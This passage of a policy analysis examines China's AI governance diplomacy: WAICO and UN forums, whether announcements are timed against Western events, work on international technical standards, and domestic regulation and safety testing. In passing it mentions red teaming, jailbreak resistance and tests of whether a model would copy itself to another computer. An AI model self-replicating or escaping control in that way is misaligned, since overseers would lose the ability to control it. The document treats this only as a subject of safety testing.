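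China accepts some role for groups outside government. Its 2025 plan, reproduced in Digital Watch's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, calls on "all parties" to act and gives industry and universities a part. China also took part in the UN's AI dialogue. The first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 other organizations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The dialogue makes no binding decisions, so the presence of these organizations posed little risk to China.

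WAICO differs from the dialogue in this respect. It has only two main organs, a council of member states and a secretariat. Companies and individuals may give it money if the council agrees, but Magliveras mentions no seat for them.

One fair argument for putting governments first is that poor countries may have a larger say when only governments vote than when everyone speaks on equal terms. The most powerful AI companies are American, and rich countries can send far more experts and campaigners to Geneva than Togo can. But many governments do not speak for all their citizens. Chinese people who object to surveillance have no independent organization that could raise the issue at the UN, and if campaigners from other countries lose their place there, hardly anyone will raise it for them.

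The position paper also proposes global principles for moving data across borders, which fills one of the gaps that Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło found in the earlier speeches. Supporters of the safety explanation can fairly cite its call for worldwide standards for testing the risks of large AI models. However, the paper still does not discuss domestic surveillance or say who would enforce the standards. China now speaks of "digital sovereignty" instead of "cyber sovereignty", and the paper uses the new term to cover AI as well.

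### Choices that would cost China something

China's support for the UN would be stronger evidence of principle if China chose the UN even when another forum suited it better. Guterres's fund, if it goes ahead, will be an early test, because China will have to decide how much to give to a fund that others control and how much to spend through WAICO, which it hosts and gets credit for. A large contribution to the fund would be hard to explain as a bid for influence, while a small one would be weaker evidence that China is seeking influence, since most governments like to control their own aid.

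WAICO could also sign a formal agreement with the UN. The International Atomic Energy Agency is independent, but it reports to the General Assembly every year and can refer serious violations to the Security Council. If China accepted regular reports to the Assembly, where countries outside WAICO could criticize WAICO's work, the claim that WAICO supplements the UN would be much more believable. A vague promise to cooperate would fit any of the readings.

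The dialogue's rules may cause disagreement sooner. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) quotes the clause that places a later session alongside a UN science forum open to many kinds of organization. Suppose most governments wanted human rights groups to speak there about surveillance. If China accepted this, it would suggest that China respects the UN's decisions even when they are unwelcome, whereas trying to keep the groups out would suggest that it cares more about government control than about the UN.

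The clearest test of whether China treats WAICO's other members as equals, even to its own disadvantage, would be whether it complied with a vote it lost. WAICO's rules allow its members to outvote China, for example by moving a training programme from Shanghai to Nairobi or by asking Chinese companies to disclose more about the models they supply. However, a host that pays many of the bills can usually prevent such a vote.

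## The timing of Chinese announcements

Several analysts see a pattern in when China presents its AI proposals. Huang, in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, calls the timing of the 2023 Initiative "striking" because Xi announced it two weeks before Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, when the G7 was also about to resume its AI talks. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* calls the American and Chinese action plans of July 2025 "dueling". The inference is that China times its proposals to answer Western ones or to get in ahead of them.

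If China timed its announcements deliberately, rivalry explains at least part of its AI diplomacy. Concern about safety could also be a motive, because a government that feared AI would want other countries to hear its ideas before a safety summit. Deliberate timing would show that Chinese officials watch their rivals closely, but it would show much less about what those officials hope to achieve.

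### Four announcements and their Western counterparts

Observers have paired four Chinese announcements with Western events:

| Chinese announcement | Date | Western event | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative | 18 October 2023 | New US chip controls | 17 October 2023 | 1 day after |
| Global AI Governance Initiative | 18 October 2023 | Bletchley summit | 1–2 November 2023 | 14 days before |
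| China-led UN resolution | 1 July 2024 | US-led UN resolution | 21 March 2024 | 102 days after |
| Action Plan | 26 July 2025 | US AI Action Plan | 23 July 2025 | 3 days after |
| Briefing on the global governance white paper | 17 June 2026 | Last scheduled day of the G7 summit in France | 17 June 2026 | Same day |

Such dates need checking, since even specialists get them wrong. CADE's *China unveils Global AI Governance Action Plan two days after US strategy* gives the wrong number of days between the two action plans.

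The UN resolutions add little to the pattern. The Chinese resolution came 102 days after the American one, which was enough time for Chinese diplomats to write a reply from scratch and negotiate it with other delegations. But almost any date has some Western AI event in the 102 days before it, so evidence that the resolution was a reply has to come from its contents and sponsors.

### Meetings with dates of their own

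China made two of these announcements at large international meetings that it had to arrange well in advance. Xi presented the Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in October 2023, and the Kremlin had said in July that Vladimir Putin would attend the forum that month. Britain had said in June that it would hold the Bletchley summit in the autumn, but it did not announce the dates until 24 August. China had therefore chosen October for the forum before it could have known the exact dates of the summit it is said to have pre-empted.

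The forum's date determined when Xi would speak, but not what he would announce. Chinese officials had eight weeks between the British announcement and the speech, enough time to write a two-page document. They may have included AI because of Bletchley, and no public evidence rules this out.

The chip controls are a much less plausible trigger. International Business Times noted that the Initiative came a day after the controls, but Beijing is twelve hours ahead of Washington in October, so it was already evening there when American officials published the rules. Xi spoke the next morning. Someone could have added a sentence overnight, but officials do not write a president's speech to foreign leaders in one night.

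China's complaints about American restrictions also predated the Initiative, as its 2022 paper on AI ethics shows. Huang notes that in July 2023 Ambassador Zhang Jun told the UN Security Council that "a certain developed country" was building exclusive small clubs. The following month, Xi proposed an AI study group for the BRICS countries. The Initiative therefore continued a year of similar diplomacy, and most of its statements about American restrictions would have made sense at any time that year.

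The Action Plan also came out at a conference whose dates had been announced in advance. By 5 June 2025, 48 days before the American plan, Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global call for AI innovators* (2025) was advertising WAIC for 26 to 28 July. Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *Press Release for Media Briefing of the Shanghai Municipal Government* (2025) records that the foreign ministry's AI coordinator, Sun Xiaobo, joined a press briefing on the preparations on 10 July. At the same briefing, an official from the industry ministry announced that the ministry would release an initiative on open-source cooperation at the conference, according to AI在线's *The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology will release the International Artificial* (2025). Chinese ministries were thus preparing documents for Shanghai at least 13 days before the American plan came out.

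China probably did not write its plan in the three days after the United States released its own. The Chinese plan has thirteen points, and the premier proposed a new international organization on the day it was released. The similar titles are probably a coincidence. *China issues action plan for global AI governance* (Zhang and Chen, 2025) mentions that China had already released an "AI Capacity-Building Action Plan" in September 2024.

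China could still have anticipated the American plan without seeing it. In January 2025 Trump gave his officials 180 days to produce an AI action plan, which put the deadline at 22 July. WAIC had opened in the first week of July in both 2023 and 2024, but in 2025 it opened about three weeks later, four days after that deadline. The organizers may have waited for Washington, but large conferences also move for ordinary reasons, such as when halls and ministers are available. The White House could also see the Shanghai dates, so the timing fits equally well with an American attempt to spoil China's conference.

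The white paper is a better candidate for deliberate timing, because officials can hold a press conference on almost any day. China Daily's *China accelerates establishment of World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) confirms that the briefing took place on Wednesday 17 June, and France had published the summit dates months earlier. Cheng, in *China pushes for global AI cooperation organization*, pointed out that the G7 was finishing its meeting without China. A paper on making global governance fairer would be a fitting reply to an exclusive summit. However, the paper covered trade wars, UN reform and many other subjects besides AI, so it must have taken months to prepare, and there is no public record of when officials picked the day. If they did pick it to upstage the G7, the choice is evidence of China's attitude to the G7 more than of its plans for AI.

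### How often dates match by chance

Western governments and their groups hold so many AI events that a Chinese announcement will often be close to one by accident. Suppose they hold ten in a year, scattered at random, and an analyst counts any Chinese announcement within 14 days of one, before or after. Each event then has a window of 29 days, made up of the day itself and 14 on either side. A random date misses a given window with probability 1 − 29/365, or about 92%, and misses all ten with probability 0.92 multiplied by itself ten times, which is about 44%. The chance of at least one match is therefore

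1 − (1 − 29/365)^10 ≈ 0.56

A government that ignored Western events when scheduling its announcements would thus announce on a "striking" date more often than not. With twenty Western events, the chance would be 81%.

The odds rule introduced earlier compares how likely a match is if China times its announcements on purpose with how likely it is otherwise. If deliberately timed announcements fell within 14 days of a Western event 90% of the time, the ratio would be 0.9 ÷ 0.56, or about 1.6. Someone who began with even odds should then put the probability of deliberate timing at about 62%, a small increase.

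Western events cluster rather than falling at random through the year, which can raise or lower the chance of a coincidental match. If all ten fell on the same day, their windows would cover only 29 days, and a date chosen at random from the whole year would match just 8% of the time. But Chinese announcements cluster too, and largely in the same months, because diplomats everywhere avoid the main holidays and attend many of the same summits. If the ten Western events and the Chinese announcement all fell at random within the same four months, the chance of a match would be about 92%, so a match would be little evidence of deliberate timing.

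The autumn of 2023 was crowded with AI policy announcements. The United States announced chip controls on 17 October. On 30 October, President Biden issued an executive order on AI and the G7 released a code of conduct for AI developers. The Bletchley summit followed, and Britain and the United States published guidelines for secure AI systems on 26 November. Any date from 3 October to 10 December would have put Xi's announcement of the Initiative within 14 days of at least one of these events.

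Closer matches are less likely to be accidents. If ten Western events fall at random over a year, an announcement has about an 18% chance of coming within three days of one, and about an 8% chance of coming within one day. These figures apply only if the announcements were chosen before anyone looked at the calendar. Observers chose these announcements largely because the dates matched, and they could choose from many kinds of Western event, including summits, laws, export controls and strategies. A one-day gap, a three-day gap and a same-day match are therefore weaker evidence of deliberate timing than they would otherwise be.

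Chinese announcements with no obvious matching Western event are easy to leave out of the count. Huang mentions Xi's August 2023 proposal of a BRICS study group when discussing the Initiative's timing, but does not match it with a Western event. He also discusses China's paper on AI ethics without noting that it came out in the same month as ChatGPT, presumably because the Chinese foreign ministry could hardly have known that OpenAI was about to release the chatbot. A fair test would list every Chinese proposal and every comparable Western event since 2023, decide in advance how close in time two events must be to match, and then count the matches.

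Western announcements also sometimes follow Chinese ones by coincidence. Chinese officials briefed foreign journalists about the Initiative on 24 November 2023, according to Geopolitechs' *The Chinese government briefed foreign media on its "Global AI Governance Initiative"*. The British and American guidelines appeared two days later. Agencies from more than a dozen countries had worked on them, so they were clearly not a rushed response to a press event in Beijing.

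Chinese commentators also infer Washington's motives from timing. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration had sought the September 2026 talks on AI because China had gained so many partners at WAIC in July. But Trump and Xi had agreed to open AI talks in May, two months before that conference. Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) notes that the American government ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products days before China's internet conference in Wuzhen. Both cases are at least as strong as the claim about the two action plans.

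### Evidence that would count for more

Evidence that China had rescheduled an event would suggest deliberate timing more strongly than the closeness of two dates does. If China had brought a conference forward soon after a Western government announced a rival event, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation. No such change is documented for any of the four Chinese announcements, and the later opening of WAIC in 2025 only hints at one.

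The clearest example of a changed date in these cases comes from the United States. The chip rules of 17 October 2023 were due to take effect after 30 days, but US regulators moved the date up to 23 October, Dahe.cn (2023) reported, citing Reuters. The chip designer Nvidia disclosed the change but did not say why the government had made it. China's ambassador sent the Initiative to the UN Secretary-General in a letter also dated 23 October, but few people would conclude that the US government changed the date to undermine the letter. Even a changed date is convincing evidence of strategic timing only when there is an independent reason to connect it with the other side's plans.

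Evidence of late redrafting would also help, such as a passage answering the American action plan that was added to China's text only after 23 July 2025. Outsiders cannot check this for the Initiative, the Action Plan or the white paper, because the Chinese government doesn't publish its drafts. UN resolutions are easier to check because many delegations see successive versions. A researcher could compare the earliest Chinese draft with the American text of March 2024 and see which clauses changed, and when.

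Officials' own accounts explain little about the timing so far. At the November 2023 briefing, Gao Lin of the Cyberspace Administration criticized the "malicious blockade" of the AI supply chain and asked how countries could govern AI together if they could not develop it together. This confirms that officials had American restrictions in mind, but the published remarks do not explain why China released the Initiative in October. Geopolitechs suggests that several agencies may have had performance targets for promoting China's views on AI governance, which would lead to announcements regardless of what Western governments were doing.

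Chinese state media linked the Initiative to the chip controls on the day of Xi's speech, when Global Times wrote that it came as the United States was intensifying its "arbitrary restrictions" on AI chips. The newspaper was making use of a coincidence, which it could do within hours, while arranging the timing in advance would have taken months. In 2025, Zhang and Chen objected in the same newspaper to Western coverage that presented the Action Plan as a move against Washington, but they did not discuss how China had chosen the date.

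*From solo to symphony* (2026), an article in the official magazine China Today about Xi's July 2026 speech at WAIC, says that "the timing is no accident". It attributes the timing to the rapid progress of AI and the lack of rules to govern it. It doesn't mention a Western event, so the phrase is not an admission that the timing was a response to one.

The evidence is firmer that China concentrates its announcements around its own events. Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* notes that in 2026 China launched WAICO and two agencies' international plans around WAIC, which Xi attended for the first time. One expert in DigiChina's *Forum* also described the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 model as "seemingly coordinated", though the company may simply have wanted to publish it while attention was high. If China saves its news for its own conference,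 some of it will fall close to Western announcements by coincidence.

### The agenda for Shenzhen

The best evidence of deliberate timing comes from the weeks before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. On 23 October, The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) cited sources who said the two governments were discussing whether AI cooperation could be one of the meeting's results. This evidence is stronger than the closeness of the dates alone, because people with some knowledge of the preparations linked the diplomacy to the meeting.

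The United States set out its agenda in public first. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in New York that the meeting would advance a dialogue on "superintelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for advanced AI. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Eight days later, in a speech to business leaders in Shenzhen, Xi called on Asia-Pacific economies to coordinate more closely on AI. Xi spoke hours before Trump landed, according to *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026).

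Xi's speech would fit in the table above, but it is weaker evidence than the sources' account because he was addressing the APEC CEO Summit, a regular event that accompanies the leaders' meeting, and China was the host. He would have spoken there that week even if Trump had not travelled, and AI would have been an obvious subject.

Before an earlier meeting, Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, China had also suggested a formal AI dialogue led by Bessent and a Chinese vice finance minister, Liao Min, according to Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*. Making a proposal just before a summit is ordinary diplomacy, since that is when the other side has to decide what to agree to. China would have done this whether it badly wanted an agreement on AI accidents or mainly wanted to look like Washington's equal.

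## Technical standards as a source of influence

China also tries to shape AI rules in expert committees that attract far less attention than summits. These committees write technical standards, which are agreed specifications for making, describing or testing something. A standard may set the shape of a plug, the format of a video file, or the steps a company should take to look for flaws in an AI model. Most standards are voluntary, but a product that does not meet them may not work with other products and may be hard to sell.

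No single body controls standard-setting. More than 200 organizations write standards for information and communication technology, according to LeidenAsiaCentre's *China's Role in Digital Standards for Emerging Technologies* (2021). ISO and IEC, which publish standards for most industries, run a joint committee on AI called SC 42. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency to which nearly every country belongs, covers communications networks and some related uses of AI, including video surveillance.

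### From a proposal to a vote

SC 42's members are national bodies, such as the Standardization Administration of China, a government agency, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private organization. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) show how one project began. At a meeting near Paris in October 2024, a working group recommended a standard for describing machine-learning models. The proposal came with a form, an outline and the nomination of Wanzhong Ma of China as editor. Britain and the United States objected and seven countries abstained, but the committee put the proposal to a twelve-week ballot.

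If members approve a proposal, experts in a working group write and comment on successive drafts. The national bodies then vote on a near-final text. Under ISO's rules, it passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 30 countries voted, eight votes against would stop it. SC 42 has given some projects 36 months from start to publication.

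A country can gain influence at every step of setting a standard. Whoever makes a proposal chooses the subject and supplies the first text, which the others must then debate. The working group's convenor runs the discussion, and the editor turns comments into wording. A secretariat organizes a committee's work and helps set its agenda. According to ISO, ANSI is the secretariat of SC 42. A country also needs allies in the final vote.

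Companies can submit proposals directly to ITU. ITU approves most technical texts by a fast route, in which a study group gives its consent and the text becomes a standard unless someone raises a serious problem during a comment period. *Architecture for big data application in video surveillance systems* (2024) took 61 days from consent to approval. Texts with policy or regulatory implications follow a slower traditional route, in which ITU formally consults governments and a single member state can block approval at the final meeting.

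### How a voluntary document reaches a market

Buyers can make a voluntary standard necessary for suppliers by asking them to meet it. In October 2025 China published a national standard for judging how well an organization manages AI risk. SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026), a bulletin from a European project that follows Chinese standardization, expects Chinese state-affiliated companies and large private ones to start asking suppliers for assessments under the standard. ITU standards can also become necessary abroad. Developing countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt them as policy, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards*, which cites the Financial Times.

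The World Trade Organization requires governments, with some exceptions, to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards. If ISO adopts a standard proposed by China, other governments will find it harder to justify a conflicting rule that keeps Chinese products out.

Patents are another source of advantage. If a company cannot meet a standard without using a patented method, the patent's owner can usually charge royalties. These royalties matter a great deal for mobile networks and video compression, but much less for a standard on managing AI risk, which contains few inventions to patent.

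### Chinese officials on standards

In 2016 Wang Xiujun, then a deputy director of the Cyberspace Administration of China, told a meeting of the country's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, that "whoever sets standards has discourse power". The remark, recorded by DigiChina, directly links technical work to the influence Xi wants for China. But Wang was speaking to people who write standards, and officials often tell an audience that its work is important. TC260's standards are also mostly domestic.

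TC260's international role in AI is fairly indirect. ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) explains that TC260 is the Chinese counterpart of ISO and IEC's committee on information security, while a different Chinese committee follows SC 42, their committee on AI. Such counterparts review international drafts and help settle the national position. TC260's AI safety framework can still have an effect abroad through other standards. The 2025 risk standard draws on the framework and on an international guide to AI risk that European standards bodies also use.

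The national strategy is better evidence than Wang's remark. In October 2021 the party's Central Committee and the cabinet issued an outline for developing standards. *China's rise as a standards power*, from the Dutch institute Clingendael, describes a broader policy of developing China's national and international standards together, so that national standards can become international ones and vice versa. Central and regional governments reportedly pay companies that lead the writing of standards. Clingendael also quotes a Chinese saying that third-tier companies make products, second-tier companies make technology and first-tier companies make standards.

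China's AI standards committee has turned this strategy into tasks. SESEC's *SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025) lists the committee's aims for 2025, which included submitting more proposals to SC 42, converting Chinese standards into international ones, and taking leadership roles in AI governance and trustworthiness. These aims are strong evidence that the committee wants influence, because they were working instructions rather than statements for a foreign audience. They don't show whether it wants influence for its own sake, for Chinese companies or for safety.

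Parts of the Chinese government disagree about how the standards system should work. Since 2014, reforms have allowed industry associations to write their own standards. According to Carnegie Endowment (2021), when researchers working for the national standards agency recommended further changes, other ministries and local bureaus fiercely resisted what they saw as a loss of their powers.

China's diplomatic documents are milder. Point eight of the Action Plan, as summarized in SESEC's *China AI Policies and Standardizations* (2025), calls for global consensus on standards and mentions ITU, ISO and IEC. This is a fairly cooperative position, because other countries can outvote China in those bodies. WAICO has no prominent role in standards so far, since its initial priorities leave out the technical guidelines once planned as its first task.

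Some of this work is happening alongside WAICO instead. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global guidelines on industrial embodied intelligence drafting begins* (2026) reports that drafters began work on global guidelines for AI-controlled industrial robots on 17 July 2026, at a standards forum during WAIC. WAICO's members could later adopt such guidelines or support them at ISO. Practitioners told Clingendael that China sometimes persuades other countries to vote with it there, although ISO's rules forbid countries to align their votes.

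### Submissions are not standards

China submitted 505 proposals to ISO and IEC in 2025, about 16% more than in 2024 (Li 2026, *2025年我国标准国际化工作成效显著*). That year the two organizations published 285 standards whose drafting China had led. Most of these must have begun as proposals in earlier years, so the two figures can't be used to calculate a success rate. Publication also doesn't show that anyone outside China uses a standard.

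China still adopts far more international standards than it leads. It adopted 1,510 in 2025, according to The Star's *China's international standards conversion at 88.9%* (2026), more than five for every Chinese-led one published that year. Adoption on this scale indicates that China is not simply trying to replace foreign rules with its own.

| Measure | China | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals to ISO and IEC, all subjects, 2025 | 505 | about 436 in 2024 |
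| Chinese-led ISO and IEC standards published, 2025 | 285 | about 225 in 2024 |
| ISO committees in which it takes part, March 2025 | 778 | Germany 721, United States 562 |
| ISO committee secretariats, March 2025 | 90 | Germany 134, United States 92 |
| SC 42 convenors, October 2024 | 1 | 12 in total |
| SC 42 editor posts renewed, October 2024 | 2 | 27 in total |

China takes part in more ISO committees than any other country in Clingendael's comparison, but it ran only two-thirds as many secretariats as Germany. It was much weaker still in SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI. The SC 42 figures are two years old, and China may have gained posts since then, but they cast doubt on claims that it dominates AI standards.

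The official totals also need careful reading because they differ between sources. Li reports 1,740 Chinese proposals and 1,183 published standards for 2021 to 2025. At a November 2025 briefing, summarized in SESEC's *Major Outcomes of China's International Standardization During 14th Five-Year Plan*, China's standards agency reported 880 proposals and 532 published standards for the same period. The agencies may have counted different things. Both sets of figures show that China is very active. The standards agency also reported that Chinese experts had become convenors of 486 more working groups.

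Submitting many standards proposals can reduce a country's influence, because delegates who have to read many weak ones may take the next one less seriously. Practitioners told Clingendael that rewards for leading standards encourage quantity over quality, and that the volume of Chinese submissions sometimes slows committees down.

### The face recognition proposal

In September 2017 the state-owned company China Telecom proposed an ITU standard for face recognition systems (ITU, *Proposed new work item on requirements for face recognition systems*, 2017). ITU registered a project on face recognition in video surveillance that November. Hardly anyone outside the study group noticed for two years.

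The project became controversial in December 2019, when the Financial Times reported on documents it had obtained from the group. According to the South China Morning Post's summary, the draft required systems to store features such as race, skin colour and birthmarks. It suggested uses including police checks in public places and comparing "the country's fugitive library with the local population library". Human rights lawyers objected that the Chinese proposals went beyond technical specification into policy.

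ITU moved the face recognition project to the traditional approval route in March 2020, although newspapers had expected fast approval. The move gave governments a much better chance to stop the project. ITU (2020) recorded that experts debated what to do at the study group's next meeting, in June and July, but reached no consensus. In April 2021, three and a half years after the project began, they agreed to abandon it, according to its work programme entry, ITU's *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (2017).

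The entry gives no reason for the change of route. The change came three months after the leak, so the criticism probably mattered, but a weak draft or disagreement among companies could also have contributed.

Other surveillance standards did much better. In June 2019, ITU approved a street-light standard from ZTE and China Mobile that allowed for optional video monitoring, according to TechSpot's *Leaked documents show Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards*. ITU's *SG16 results (Online, 19-30 April 2021)* (2021) records that the face recognition experts also submitted three surveillance texts for fast-track approval at that meeting and began work on another about intelligent cameras. The camera text was ready for consent 18 months later. These texts drew far less attention than one that listed race as a feature to store.

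The case shows that a committee can stop a Chinese proposal once other governments are watching, but this depends heavily on someone noticing the proposal. Abandoning the project did not keep face recognition out of international standards, since ISO/IEC (2025) later published a standard on biometric identification in public spaces, written in a different committee system.

### Commerce, and the same ambition elsewhere

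Companies have a commercial reason to write standards, because a standard that matches how their products already work forces rivals to redesign theirs. Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019) describes gaining this advantage as a long-standing aim of Chinese policy. That aim would explain the face recognition proposal even without any wish to spread surveillance, since China Telecom, ZTE and the camera maker Dahua all stood to sell equipment.

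Chinese companies also want help with rules that others have written. In April 2026, more than 30 experts from Huawei, Alibaba and other organizations met officials from three agencies in Beijing. SESEC reports that they discussed Chinese companies' poor alignment with international standards and difficulty adapting to foreign rules, and concluded that standards had become critical for entering overseas markets. One would expect exporters to have these concerns, which fit a motive of protecting Chinese industry better than a plan to remake the world order.

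Commercial motives only partly explain China's work on technical standards. One of China's aims for 2025 was to lead a committee's work on AI governance, which brings little direct benefit to a company. State payments and instructions also make it easier for officials to steer companies towards national goals.

Western companies and governments also seek influence through technical standards. European and North American businesses participate heavily in the bodies that write internet and mobile standards, which makes the ITU an attractive alternative for Chinese businesses, according to Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses*. Basu notes that the American AI plan of 2025 promotes US standards and aims to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. China's pursuit of influence through standards is therefore normal for a large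 economy, although the content of a particular standard may be objectionable.

### Safety tests as common ground

Safety testing is where China could most easily gain influence while also making other countries safer. In April 2026, Singapore proposed an international standard for testing generative AI. It covers benchmarking, which compares models on common tasks, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. InDiplomacy (2026) reported that SC 42 took up the proposal at a meeting with experts from more than 35 countries, including China, Britain and the United States.

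If laboratories in Shanghai and London used the same testing method, each could interpret the other's results without seeing the model's parameters. A Chinese expert who improved the method would give China some influence without making the test worse. As a small example, one of the two Chinese editors whom SC 42 reappointed in 2024 was already working on a technical specification about keeping automated AI systems controllable.

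The two aims could still conflict over which dangers to test for. SESEC lists the main risks in China's 2025 risk standard as discrimination, biased data, invasion of privacy, deepfakes and "information cocoons" (feeds that show people only what they already like). The list omits loss of control and help with weapons. A shared standard that covered only the listed risks might spread Chinese methods while doing little about the most serious accidents. One that included political content would be worse, because foreign testers would help enforce censorship.

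A test method also does not set a passing result. Two countries could run the same test on a model that helps users make a pathogen, and one could still allow its release. Governments would have to agree on a limit separately, which is harder because a limit could keep a company's best model off the market. Three years is a long time to spend writing a test for models that change every few months, so SC 42 may do better to standardize how testers record and report their work than to standardize the questions they ask.

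China's response to Singapore's proposal could help reveal its motives, because Singapore would get most of the credit. SC 42's resolutions list the countries that object, so outsiders can see some of what China opposes. China would give up little by supporting the proposal in the committee, but if it required Chinese developers to pass a demanding version of the test at home, that would be good evidence that it cares about safety.

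## Chinese AI policy at home compared with its words abroad

China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement in November 2026, according to Xinhua, but has not yet passed a general law on AI. Ratification was easier, because a strict AI law would restrict the companies China relies on for growth.

China's rules for AI companies at home are better evidence of the government's priorities than its advice to other countries. China urges governments to keep AI under human control, test it for risks, prepare for emergencies, share it openly and make it fair. It has acted on all five at home, but its binding rules mostly deal with content and consumer protection, while its measures against loss of control are mostly advice.

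### Binding rules and a delayed law

China's main binding rules on generative AI are the interim measures that took effect in August 2023. If a service could shape public opinion, the company has to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator before launch. Angela Zhang, in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, described China in 2024 as the only country that required a licence to launch such a service.

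Zhang nevertheless considers the rules lenient. The Chinese government invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little reason to be strict with them. She argues that the measures gave the public little protection and mainly signalled support for growth. She also warns that regulators could fall so far behind the technology that accidents or even disasters follow. The measures apply only to services for the public, so a laboratory could train a model that is very good at hacking and use it internally without any assessment.

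Later rules have been similarly careful not to burden companies. The final rules on AI companions ban companies from offering minors a virtual partner or family member, but regulators dropped requirements that would have been hard to meet at scale, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. China also added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, but AI Safety in China noted that the clause created no new legal duties.

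Work on the general AI law, which stalled in 2024, has resumed. In March 2026 the head of the legislature promised more research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026), although he listed four other laws that the legislature would write that year. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reported that the cabinet put faster work on a comprehensive AI law on its agenda in May. On 3 November an official of the state planning agency repeated the promise and added that China would write safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to Caixin. The cabinet had also planned a law in 2023, so these promises are weak evidence that one is close.

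Two Chinese legal scholars, Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin, defend the delay in passing a national AI law in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026). They argue that rules for particular sectors can be more precise, and that courts and pilot schemes will show what a national law should contain. This makes sense for hospitals and driverless cars but is less convincing for loss of control, which could begin in a laboratory that belongs to no regulated sector. For now, Zhi and Dai would prioritize removing legal barriers to AI development.

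China's spending and targets also favour growth. The cabinet's AI Plus programme, launched in August 2025, aims to spread AI throughout the economy. The party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan call for China to lead the world in industrial uses of AI and to improve its AI laws and ethics rules. In October 2026 Caixin reported that a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (over $8 billion) had invested in a first batch of projects, and that the state had finished distributing 800 billion yuan of policy finance for the digital economy, AI and other fields. These totals do not show how much of the money goes to making AI safer.

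### What the security assessment looks for

China Media Project argues that China's safety testing puts the party's political security first. Under a standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. The standard lists 31 risks, and violations of "core socialist values" come first. One of the bodies that drafted the standard helped write sample questions that treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and Taiwan's democratization as a threat to national unity.

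China Media Project also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The responses from Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and stated that the government was working hard to protect the cultures of all ethnic groups. The response from Alibaba's Qwen3 included some, along with government-sponsored initiatives. One question to each model is a small test, but the answers are what one would expect from the sample questions.

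The best reply is that one system can do both jobs. China's regulator can already keep a model off the public market, and developers have staff and routines for testing. Officials could expand the same question bank to cover making pathogens. Other countries also test for some of the 31 risks.

In July 2026, a centre under the industry ministry began building a benchmark that combines the two kinds of test. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that it will cover content safety and "value alignment" as well as privacy, fairness and resistance to jailbreaks. It will cover 31 risks in all, so the centre may well be using the existing list.

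This reply works better for some dangers than for others. Testers can use a bank of questions to find out whether a model will explain how to make a weapon, but to find out whether it would copy itself to another computer, they have to give it tasks and watch what it does. A company that has to revise 2,000 questions every month may also have less time for such tests.

### A framework without legal force

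The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which the standards committee TC260 released in September 2025, covers these dangers in much more detail. It includes nearly thirty risks. The Straits Times reported that "preventing loss of control" is one of its general principles. Its appendix on trustworthy AI puts human control first and calls for a system that leaves the final decision to humans at critical stages.

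It was also the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the risks of open-weight models, according to Sheehan and Singer. The drafters warned that a flaw in a widely used model can spread to every product that other developers build on it, and that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". But the only remedy they offered was better assessment of how flaws spread, which would not stop criminals. Sheehan and Singer call the remedies "unsatisfying".

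The Framework has no legal force. It includes a scheme for grading AI systems by how intelligent they are, what they are used for and how widely. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists five levels of risk. The drafters left regulators to adapt the scheme to their own sectors. Sheehan and Singer compare the Framework to the voluntary risk guidance of the American standards agency NIST, but expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster.

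So far, China has moved fastest on AI-generated content. Within four months of the Framework's first edition, TC260 had mapped out the standards it would need, and by October 2025 it had finished some of the standards on labelling such content. Labels help people recognize fake videos, but they don't help keep a model under control. In early 2026 the committee set up a working group for AI safety, which AI Safety in China expects could speed up other standards.

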